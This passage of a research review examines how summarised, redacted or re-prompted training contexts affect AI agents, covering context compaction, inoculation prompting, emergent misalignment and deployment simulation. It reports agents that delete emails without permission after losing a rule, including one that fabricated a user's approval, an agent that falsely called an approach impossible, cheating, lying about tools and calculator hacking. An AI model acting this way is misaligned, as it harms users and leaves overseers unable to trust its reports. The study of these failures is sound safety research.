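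The software often keeps the full history in storage but stops sending it to the model, because summarising it again for every request would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that using Claude Fable 5 to turn 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes.

After compaction, the agent's real context is the summary plus whatever has happened since, even if the stored transcript is more complete. If a developer trains the agent on full histories but it will act on summaries, it may learn to rely on details it won't have. The opposite mismatch can occur when a developer has kept only summaries and trains on those, but the agent will act on full histories. These contain instructions and events that were missing in training.

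*ReSum* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) measured the first mismatch in agents that search the web. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026) measured both, but it cut off old history instead of summarising it. *SWE-AGILE* (Lian, Liu et al., 2026) matched the training contexts to those in use and measured neither mismatch. None of the three papers trained an agent on summaries and then tested it on full histories.

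### What summaries lose

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions. A language model found 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction and checked whether the next summary contained each one. It judged that about 81% survived, compared with 75.5% according to a judge from a different model family.

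Summaries dropped 6.2% of the specifications of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could do or change. An agent can often recover a specification by rereading the files it has written, but a rule such as "don't touch the database" may exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue the task, which may leave out instructions it needs to do the task correctly.

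Models differed widely in a separate test, ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program. The agent must not copy the original, use the internet, or submit anything other than its own work. The models were told to include constraints that should persist when they wrote summaries, but GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of these three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. Developers have since released newer models, which may write better summaries.

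Across the three models, the average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 in the tenth. The two GPT models compacted more often and dropped more rules, so some of this rise may come from their larger share of the later summaries. But losses also build up when a single model does all the compacting. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, repeatedly compacted 20 agents' instruction files using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The compacted files contained 53% of the safety rules after one round and 10% after five.

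In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that rules survived 17% of the time on average, a much lower rate than Salle and colleagues found. Wang and Zhang's test was harder, because they usually inserted a single rule at the start of about 100,000 tokens of unrelated material, and most of their summarising models were small open ones. The best of these kept 28.6% of rules that people had written into real software requests.

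### Unauthorised deletions after compaction

Wang and colleagues also tested whether losing a rule changes what an agent does. In an experiment they reported in August 2026, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox of 460 emails. The user asked it to suggest deletions but added, "don't act until I tell you to". The inbox exceeded the agent's 100,000-token limit, so its history was compacted partway through. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, without authorising any deletions.

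The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each with five different phrases, such as "Keep going", which gave 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions. When the first message after compaction repeated the rule, it did so in 13.

The summary omitted the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%). It deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions whose summary kept the rule (8%). These percentages are less precise than they would be from 100 independent sessions, because each group of five shares a history and a summary.

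The drop from 30% to 13% is better evidence about the effect of the missing rule than the rise from zero to 30%, because the agent resumed from the same summary and inbox with and without the reminder. The rise is harder to interpret because the agent was further through its task after compaction, and the team did not run an agent to the same point with its full history. Even with the reminder, the agent failed 13 times, so supplying the rule doesn't guarantee obedience. In one of these failures, it wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email.

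### A decision that existed only in the reasoning

A summary can also lose the agent's own decisions. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines a coding session in which the agent had worked out how to make text copy cleanly from a terminal. It recorded the decision only in its reasoning, which the summarising software does not read. After the history was summarised, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

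Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before the compaction. The agent followed its original plan in all 15 runs with its full history and in 13 of 35 with the software's default summary. It followed the plan in 24 of 35 runs with a method that keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word and lets the agent search its earlier history. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra, followed the plan in none of 20 runs with the default summary and in 14 of 20 with a version of the word-for-word method that could not retrieve the earlier reasoning.

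The runs without compaction used a slightly different configuration of the model, and all the runs come from one session, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. The results still show how much a rater's judgement can depend on which record they read. A rater with the full history can see that the agent contradicts its own finding, but a rater with a summary that omits the finding may take the agent's claim as an honest report of a limitation.

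### What a missing rule could teach

Suppose a developer has kept only a summary of an inbox session, and the summary describes the task as clearing out promotional emails. What the model learns depends on what the agent did and on whether the person judging the agent knew the rule.

| Agent's action | Judge knew about the rule | Judge read only the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested deletions and waited | Marked good, so the model learns to wait for no visible reason | May be marked bad for leaving the task unfinished, so the model learns to act without permission |
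| Deleted the emails | Marked bad, so the model learns to avoid what appears to be its task | May be marked good, so the model learns that deletion is acceptable |

This is an inference from how the training methods work. None of the studies here trained a model on logs that had lost their rules.

Knowing the rule lets a judge label each action correctly but does not add the reason for the label to the training context. If the summaries also omit any permission the user gave, the model can learn only how often deletion was approved, as with the distressed callers. After release, the full history would show whether the user had given permission, but this training would not have taught the model to act on that information.

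Pairing an action taken from a summary with the full history can also teach the model to break rules it can see. Suppose the agent deleted emails because its summary omitted the rule against doing so, and the developer rewards the session for producing a tidy inbox. If the training context is the stored transcript, the model learns to ignore an explicit rule that the original agent could no longer see after compaction. Penalising the deletion would rightly teach the model to follow visible rules, but the agent already followed the rule when it was visible. It would still need to learn what to do when a summary doesn't make clear what it is allowed to do.

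Rules may also be missing most often where agents broke them. In ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues found that cheating began before the first compaction, so losing a rule in compaction cannot have started it. They suggest that an agent already doing something forbidden may have little reason to restate the rule in its summary. If so, training on summaries would make violations look acceptable more often than if rules were lost at random. Summaries can also contain false information. Woolford and Suzuki cite research in which agents' summaries included approvals that no user had given, which led to unauthorised actions.

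### When a summary is sufficient

By the standard that Zhang and colleagues set in *COMEM*, a summary s is sufficient if the agent acts on it as it would on the full history h:

π(a | s, recent steps) = π(a | h)

Here π is the agent's probability of taking action a. The agent also receives its most recent steps word for word, partly because a smaller model writes the summary in the background while the agent keeps working. COMEM is designed for speed, and it ran about 1.4 times as fast as an agent with its full history while preserving most of the performance on software tasks.

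The equation can hold for many steps even though the summary has lost an important rule. While the inbox agent is still reading emails, its next action is to open another page, whether or not it has permission to delete. If the rule changes only one of its next 20 actions, a summary that omits the rule passes at 19 steps and fails at the one where the agent deletes something. A developer concerned about obedience would therefore need to test the summary at steps where a rule changes the right action.

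The model writing a summary doesn't know which steps those will be. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest summary able to answer a given set of later questions, within a given error rate, is the same size as a message in a standard communication problem. In that problem, one person knows the history, another knows the question, and only the first can send a message. The more the later questions can vary, the more the message may have to contain. In practice, a developer can keep every rule more easily than every detail, because rules are usually few and short.

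### ReSum

ReSum trains a web-search agent on the summaries it will use. When the agent approaches its limit of 32,000 tokens, a separate model summarises the agent's findings, and the agent restarts with the original question and the summary. For training, Wu and colleagues cut the agent's history at each summary. An attempt with two summaries becomes three training examples, one starting from the question alone and two starting from the question and a summary.

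Only the final answer earns a reward, so the method has to share the credit with earlier segments. The agent tries each question eight times, and each attempt's advantage is

A = (R − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.7. Every segment of that attempt receives the same 1.7, including a segment that ended long before the answer. The method thus rewards the agent both for continuing well from a summary and for gathering material that led to a useful one.

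For comparison, the team trained a second agent with ordinary reinforcement learning on unsummarised histories, then ran both agents with summaries. The second agent had the first mismatch because it was trained on full histories but acted on summaries. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged across three benchmarks.

| Agent, run with summaries | Before this training | Trained on full histories | Trained on summaries |
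|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-3B | 18.6 | 21.4 | 22.5 |
| WebSailor-7B | 22.2 | 23.7 | 27.3 |
| WebSailor-30B | 29.1 | 30.9 | 33.4 |

In tests by Wu and colleagues, ordinary training on full histories raised scores on work with summaries by an average of 2.0 points, a little under half the 4.4-point gain from training on summaries. They conclude that the benefits of ordinary training do not transfer to work with summaries, but their scores support a milder conclusion. The results varied by benchmark. On GAIA, which had only 103 questions in this test, the two methods tied for the largest agent and full-history training was slightly better for the smallest.

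Matching the contexts may not explain the whole difference. The team allowed 60 tool calls per attempt in the summary-based training but only 40 in the ordinary training, and only the summary-based training let an attempt continue after it ran out of space. Agents trained with summaries therefore had more chances to learn from long searches.

Wu and colleagues did not measure how well the summary-trained agent works with long, unsummarised histories. They give an example in which the agent solved a question before needing a summary, but its training also included short attempts like this.

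### SWE-AGILE

SWE-AGILE removes less from the history. At each step, its coding agent writes detailed reasoning, a short digest of that reasoning, and an action. The software keeps the detailed reasoning for the last two to five steps and only the digests for earlier ones. All actions and tool results stay in the context.

Lian and colleagues turn every step into a separate snapshot in which digests have already replaced older reasoning. They do this because training on one continuous history would let the model use old reasoning that it won't have later. The loss covers only the current reasoning, digest and action.

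The original Qwen3-8B solved 15.83% of 500 real software problems. Imitation training on about 2,200 ordinary solutions lowered the original model's score to 14.83%, while the SWE-AGILE version of that training raised it to 21.45%. Adding reinforcement learning brought the ordinary method to 16.03% and SWE-AGILE to 24.05%.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of snapshots, because the training data also changed. The ordinary solutions contained little reasoning, so the team told a much larger model which action came next at each step and had it write detailed reasoning leading to that action. The training contexts therefore contain this rebuilt reasoning. To measure the effect of matching alone, the team would have needed to train another model on the same rebuilt reasoning, presented as continuous histories.

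### Both mismatches in one experiment

Agent World Model, the system built by Wang, Xu and colleagues, generates practice applications such as online shops, in which agents learn to use tools. The team trained Qwen3-4B in 526 of these. In one version, training adjusted the probability of each action given the full history up to step t. In the other, it used only the last three steps:

log π(action at t | all steps up to t)  or  log π(action at t | steps t−2 to t)

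The team then tested each trained model with full histories and with the three-step limit. The table shows the models' success rates on τ²-bench, which contains long customer-service conversations, and BFCLv3, which tests the use of software functions and includes many single-turn tasks.

| History in training | History in use | τ²-bench (%) | BFCLv3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 15.92 | 55.35 |
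| Full | Last three steps | 16.10 | 56.80 |
| Last three steps | Last three steps | 22.57 | 64.50 |
| Last three steps | Full | 9.35 | 61.85 |

Removing old steps barely affected the model trained on full histories, and Wang and colleagues suggest that removing irrelevant turns may even have helped. The model trained on short histories did best with short histories. On τ²-bench, its success rate fell by more than half when it received the full conversation.

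The two rows for use with full histories come close to the direct test of transfer, with the model trained on full histories as the real-context control. On τ²-bench, the model trained on shortened histories scored 9.35%, below both the control (15.92%) and Qwen3-4B before this training (15.83%). Giving a model more information in use than it had in training can therefore harm its performance, even when the extra information is accurate. On BFCLv3, however, the model trained on shortened histories beat the control, 61.85% to 55.35%, perhaps because many tasks were too short for the limit to matter.

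Cutting off old history is a harsher change than summarising it, because a summary can retain the goal and the main findings. An agent trained on summaries might therefore adapt better to full histories. But it might also learn to depend on a tidy account of its progress that a full history doesn't contain. The experiment used one small model and cannot settle this.

### Better task scores are not obedience

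The gains from matched training are all in task success. ReSum rewards correct answers. SWE-AGILE's reinforcement learning rewards successful solutions, with a bonus for compressing the reasoning, and Agent World Model rewards task completion and correctly formatted tool calls. None of the three teams measured whether its agent kept obeying a user's restrictions after losing part of its history.

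Task scores can hold steady or rise while other behaviour gets worse. Salle and colleagues found that compacting earlier and more often barely changed the task scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, although their summaries were losing rules. Agent World Model training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's overall BFCLv3 score from 53.83% to 65.94%, but lowered its score on the hallucination section from 76.42% to 70.80%. The Agent World Model team thinks its format reward caused the drop by encouraging tool use and penalising refusals.

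The methods also differ in which rules they preserve. SWE-AGILE keeps the user's messages and shortens only the agent's reasoning. ReSum repeats the original question word for word, so any rule in it survives. But it instructs the summariser to include only information that helps answer the question, so the summary could easily omit a rule that the user added later.

Keeping rules outside the summary avoids this dependence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose a method in which a small model reads each user message, copies lasting instructions into a list, and adds the list to the context after every compaction. The list retained more than 90% of rules in all three main test settings. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%, although they measured it with two-choice questions, where guessing would be right half the time. A developer could add the same list to rebuilt training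 contexts, but the list would also have to record when the user withdraws a rule or gives permission.

The safest way to store feedback is to keep both the full history and the exact summary the agent received before each response. The developer can then train on the agent's real context and use the full history to judge whether the action was right. To test whether aligned behaviour transfers, researchers could repeat Agent World Model's four-way comparison with summaries and count unauthorised actions, as in the inbox experiment. They would need sessions where the user permits an action as well as sessions where the user forbids it, because otherwise an agent that never deletes anything would appear perfectly obedient.

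## Responses trained under a different prompt from the one that produced them

Redacting a log or summarising an agent's history changes the context of a stored response as a side effect. Some researchers change the context on purpose, by training a model to give a response under a different prompt from the one that produced it. Because the response stays the same, these experiments can isolate the effect of context better than most studies of rebuilt inputs.

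### Moving a response from one prompt to another

Suppose a model writes response y under prompt A. A developer can train on (A, y), which keeps the real context, or on (B, y), where B is a different prompt. The imitation penalty for the second pair, −log π(y|B), is large if the model rarely gives y under prompt B.

Suppose a coding model receives a problem and one test. Prompt A asks for a general solution, and the model writes one 95% of the time. Prompt B says that only the test matters, and the model writes a general solution 50% of the time and otherwise cheats by hard-coding the expected answer. If we treat all general solutions as one response, training on it under prompt A gives a loss of only 0.05, so the model learns almost nothing. Under prompt B the loss is 0.69, and training teaches the model to solve the problem properly even when the prompt permits cheating.

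Azarbal and colleagues introduced this method and named it recontextualisation. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes it as sampling responses from prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then training on those responses under prompts that permit misbehaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method can reduce specification gaming, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring rule during reinforcement learning.

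Changing the prompt can also weaken good behaviour. For example, a teacher might ask for code with a security flaw to show to a class, and the model supplies it. If the log omits the teacher's explanation, the training pair shows an assistant giving flawed code to somebody who wanted working code. If the model gives flawed code 90% of the time when asked for it and 1% of the time otherwise, the penalty for this response is 0.11 with the explanation and 4.6 without it.

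Dubiński and colleagues describe two datasets that closely match this example. Both contain the same insecure code, but in only one do users give a legitimate reason for requesting it. GPT-4o trained on the unexplained version gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice, to 20% of questions unrelated to code. This spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment. The datasets' creators found no such spread in models trained on the explained version. The comparison shows that losing explanations could cause emergent misalignment, although the creators added them to existing code instead of deleting them from a log.

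### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting uses the same effect to limit the harm from bad training data. If a dataset contains a bad habit that is hard to filter out, the developer adds a request for that habit to the training prompts, then leaves the request out when using the model. Two teams developed the technique at about the same time and gave their papers the same main title.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it with imitation training in four settings.

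| Model | Wanted skill | Bad habit learnt from the data | What the added instruction asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | Writing Python | Code that passes only the visible test | Code that works only on that test |
| Llama 3 8B | Scoring restaurant reviews | Higher scores for reviews that mention ambience | Higher scores for those reviews |
| Gemma 2B | Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with users' wrong answers | Behaving as if the user's answer is correct |
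| Qwen-2-7B | Writing persuasive replies | Insulting the other person | A mean and disrespectful reply |

In the Gemma data, the user's answer was always correct, but training on replies that confirmed it taught the model to agree with wrong answers too. In each setting, the better instructions reduced the habit and left most of the skill intact. In the coding setting, every training solution was a cheat, yet with two of the four instructions the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. Wichers and colleagues think the cheats taught the model Python syntax and how to follow requests, without teaching it to cheat when nobody asked it to.

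Training with the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. In four of five cases, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

As a side effect, the technique made two of the six models tested more likely to follow instructions that asked for the bad behaviour. One of these, Qwen 2.5, also complied with harmful requests in general more often. Applying the technique to clean data did little damage to the wanted skills, although the model trained on persuasive replies became worse at following instructions.

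Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered other questions in English. It often still used capitals, but somewhat less often than when it was trained without the instruction.

They then tried a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. It substantially reduced misalignment in all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code.

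A further experiment suggests that the instruction's meaning matters. The team first taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers. "You are Bob" now blocked Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak it, but a matching test with Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect. Tan and colleagues propose that an instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The two penalties in the teacher example, 0.11 and 4.6, illustrate this.

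### When the training prompt becomes a trigger

Inoculation may leave the habit in place under prompts that resemble the training ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that match facts about Hitler's life, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all requested the same unusual answer format. When the team asked the trained model its name and requested that format, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

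They repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten resulting models gave the name in no more than 1% of replies. Restoring the training instruction raised the rate to nearly 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back at substantial rates that varied widely between models. The size of the problem depends on the wording, since a different inoculation instruction left a much narrower trigger.

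Ordinary features of the training data can also become triggers. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in a code template. A developer who tested only with ordinary chat prompts would have missed nearly all of the misalignment.

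The trigger can also be a description of the setting. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model trained with system prompts that placed it in an environment with an invented word for a name. On one test set, its misalignment rate was 21% with the default prompt, 38% when the prompt mentioned a sandbox and 43% when it mentioned a simulation. Such words also appear in tests of AI systems, so a response to this kind of trigger could be mistaken for a model recognising that it is being tested.

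Comparing the wording of prompts may not reveal which ones will trigger a suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that suppressed behaviours returned more strongly under prompts that put the model in an internal state close to the one the training context produced. Similarity of internal state predicted the return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is a correlation from Qwen2.5 models and two behaviours, so it doesn't prove that the internal state causes the return.

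Training a model on its own responses can make the training instruction a weaker trigger for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions wrongly, then trained GPT-4.1 on one set of answers or the other, with the same instruction in the training prompts. When given that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions after training on its own responses and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Two similarly worded but harmless instructions caused no misalignment after training on its own responses. In a repeat with other models, training on a model's own responses helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

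Dubiński and colleagues report results from Anthropic that are closer to the case of rebuilt contexts. In Anthropic's reinforcement learning, the same inoculation instruction was present when the model wrote its responses and when it trained on them, and this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic also tried adding permission to cheat to finished episodes and training the model to imitate them. This did not prevent misalignment, especially in agent tasks. The added permission made each episode a rebuilt context, but the switch from reinforcement learning to imitation could also explain the worse result.

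Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tested a remedy on six combinations of model and behaviour. They took the 5% of training examples that showed the wanted behaviour without the bad habit, paired them with varied ordinary prompts, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. The other examples kept the inoculation instruction. On average, the resulting models showed less of the bad habit under unrelated prompts, and more of the wanted behaviour, than models trained with ordinary inoculation. The gains were smaller when the team repeated the same clean examples equally often but gave them all the inoculation instruction, so the variety of prompts contributed to the improvement.

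### Good advice in the wrong setting

A model can also carry a response into a new context by itself. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on advice that was right in its own setting and tested them in settings where similar advice would be wrong. For example, researchers should often keep and share their data so that others can check their work, but an app should not treat its users' private data the same way.

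The team used GPT-5.6 Sol to write 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions in each of three areas. For gender equality, the training examples were about selecting animals by sex, and the test questions were about people. For physical safety, the training examples described real risks, such as animals jumping from cliffs, and the test questions asked what people should do. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers before and after training.

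| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.0 → 11.9 | 6.9 → 18.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 → 29.2 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 → 43.6 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 25.8 → 31.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4 → 51.1 | 2.2 → 28.2 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion. Unlike emergent misalignment, it mostly stayed within the matching area, and general alignment tests barely detected it. Rewording the test questions reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, so shared vocabulary was only part of the cause.

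The models' internal representations of the training and test questions were very similar, and training shifted both in similar directions. When the team reduced that similarity during training, misalignment fell in most settings, which is evidence that the similarity helps cause the confusion.

Fixing the misalignment required examples from the affected setting. On the privacy task, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding 50 good answers to privacy questions brought misalignment back to about its original level. Putting good examples in the prompt also removed most of the problem. Both remedies require the developer to know which setting is at risk.

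The team designed its training and test questions to resemble each other, so the rates in the table don't show how common context confusion is in practice. But the team also found context confusion with Dolly, an existing training dataset. Training on 391 Dolly examples that involved choosing between options such as vehicles increased unfair choices between groups of people more than training on 391 random Dolly examples did.

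Redaction and summarisation could make this problem worse by removing the words that distinguish two settings. If a log keeps "share the records with the other team" but omits that the records are soil measurements, an approved reply may look like advice about any records, including medical ones. Bakman and colleagues did not test altered prompts, so this is an inference from the role similarity played in their results.

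### Answering or declining according to the source

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* how a model can learn the wrong cue when examples of two behaviours come from different sources. They wanted models to answer a question when the supplied text contained the evidence and to say "I don't know" when it did not. Some questions came from single-hop collections, which require only one fact, and others from multi-hop collections, which require combining several.

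In one version of the training data, all the multi-hop questions had enough evidence and all the single-hop questions lacked it, so the model could earn its reward by recognising the type of question without checking the evidence. A second version reversed this. A third included each question twice, once with enough evidence and once without. The team trained the models by reinforcement learning and tested them on both types of question, with and without enough evidence. The table gives the error rates for Llama-3.1-8B in per cent.

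| Training data | Answered without evidence: multi-hop | Answered without evidence: single-hop | Declined despite evidence: multi-hop | Declined despite evidence: single-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.6 | 45.4 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Multi-hop with evidence, single-hop without | 63.4 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 61.7 |
| Single-hop with evidence, multi-hop without | 3.3 | 83.2 | 95.6 | 1.1 |
| Each question both ways | 18.1 | 13.7 | 10.6 | 7.7 |

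After training on the second version, Llama declined 95.6% of multi-hop questions even when the answer was available. Reversing the sources reversed its errors, which is strong evidence that it was responding to the source. Training on both versions of each question largely fixed this, because question type no longer predicted the reward.

The effect was weaker in Qwen3-4B. With the first arrangement, it declined to answer 26.5% of single-hop questions that had enough evidence, compared with 5.2% when the sources were reversed. Models trained on mismatched data can therefore differ in how much they rely on the source.

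### Traces left by rebuilding

The same problem could arise when a company trains on a mixture of real and rebuilt calls. Suppose the support line has recordings of its 800 ordinary calls but only transcripts of the 200 from distressed callers, where the approved reply is to check in. It rebuilds those 200 in a synthetic voice and uses the original recordings for the rest. The rule "check in when the voice is synthetic" then fits all 1,000 examples. A model that learned this rule would score perfectly on similar data but never check in with a real caller. The rule would be easy to learn, since Ge and colleagues' classifier could distinguish human from synthetic speech almost perfectly. In text, a label such as [NAME] or the standard opening of a summary could be the same kind of cue.

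The results from Zhang, Peng and their team support this concern most directly, because in their data the source separated the two behaviours, as the synthetic voice does here. But their models read text, and nobody in these studies tested whether a voice model would learn the same shortcut.

If a developer rebuilds every training example, the trace no longer separates one reply from another. The evidence on whether behaviour then transfers is mixed. Wichers and colleagues added unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, to every training prompt. When tested without those instructions, the models still cheated much more than models trained with a proper inoculation instruction. Tan and colleagues found that an irrelevant instruction did not prevent emergent misalignment. In both cases the learned behaviour carried over to prompts without the trace, which is encouraging for a developer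 who wants good behaviour to transfer.

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke found more cases in which behaviour depended on irrelevant details. Across seven experimental set-ups, fixed prompts unrelated to the data sometimes, but not always, confined a learned trait to the training context. In the insecure-code setting, training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with a standard helpful-assistant prompt was enough to reduce emergent misalignment. Each result comes from a single training run, so some differences may be chance. Using many rephrasings of the inoculation instruction often restored the wanted behaviour, but also tended to bring back the unwanted one.

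Learning can also persist when a large part of the training context is removed. In *EKLAV*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge search results with a stronger model's reasoning in the context, then tested them without it. The models scored 2.2 to 3.1 points higher on a 100-point scale for ranking results than models trained to reproduce the reasoning. The study measured only ranking ability, and its models wrote their own reasoning during the test, which partly replaced the reasoning that had been removed.

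Developers can reduce the risk by ensuring that the trace does not predict the reply. The support line could rebuild some of its ordinary calls in the same synthetic voices as the distressed ones, and include some human recordings of distressed callers. It could then check for a learned cue by rebuilding recordings that the model has not trained on, keeping the original words and tone. If the model checks in with the synthetic version of a distressed caller but not with the human recording, it has probably tied the behaviour to the sound of the synthesiser.

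## Replayed conversations and simulated tools

A test on rebuilt inputs is informative only if the model behaves there as it does in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, published by OpenAI in June 2026) measured how closely behaviour in rebuilt contexts matches behaviour in real ones for OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The study did not train models on the rebuilt contexts, so it can't show whether trained behaviour transfers, but it makes the comparison on a far larger scale than the voice studies did.

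### How the replay works

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. The researchers choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They remove everything after the chosen message in each conversation, and the new model writes its own reply. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, labels the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the resulting rates are the forecast for the new model. After the new model's release, the researchers run the same grader on its real conversations and compare the rates.

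They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful ways of treating users, such as hate, unsafe help with self-harm and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine include inventing tool results, fabricating facts and falsely claiming to be working in the background. An automated audit also searches the replayed conversations for misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.

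A replayed conversation is a rebuilt context even though most of its text is original. Software has removed identifying details, which carries the same risks as any redaction. Web searches and other tools may return different results from those the older model received. The conversation also contains the older model's replies, and the new model might have taken it in another direction. The researchers simulate only one reply per conversation because early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

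The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also excluded conversations with attached files because the researchers' software couldn't process them. The forecasts therefore don't cover a lawyer who uploads a contract or a company that builds a product on the model.

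### Forecasts and outcomes

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across its forecasts. If the true rate were 10 incidents per 100,000 replies, a forecast of either 15 or 6.67 would be wrong by that factor.

The researchers also checked whether replay predicted which problems would become more or less common, and compared it with Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Across nine kinds of disallowed content and three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these, compared with seven for Challenging Prompts. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times. An ordinary sample of real conversations was therefore much better at predicting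 large changes than real conversations chosen for their difficulty.

The 12 out of 13 figure excludes misalignment categories such as lying about tools. In those categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 included both the best result and the worst. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
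| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it failed to predict the rise in calculator hacking, in which a model uses the browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Replay predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear. Instead, its rate more than tripled, to 21 times the predicted rate.

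A simpler forecast is that nothing will change. Replay was more accurate than that forecast for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better on the statistical measure the researchers chose in advance. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was more accurate in eight, but a developer does not know before release which rates will change that much.

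Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes could not have influenced the forecasts, but the forecasts in the table don't entirely predate the release. The team later corrected two errors that had favoured replay. With these fixed, replay estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, but the researchers say this result should not count as confirmatory.

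The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real traffic. Applied retrospectively to GPT-5.1, it would have found calculator hacking before release. That result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

### Changed conversations and an unfaithful environment

A forecast can fail because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own users' conversations. Let r(5.4→5.2) be GPT-5.4's rate of misbehaviour when it continues conversations from GPT-5.2's users, r(5.4→5.4) its rate when it continues conversations from its own users, and r(5.4) its rate in real use. Then

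r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

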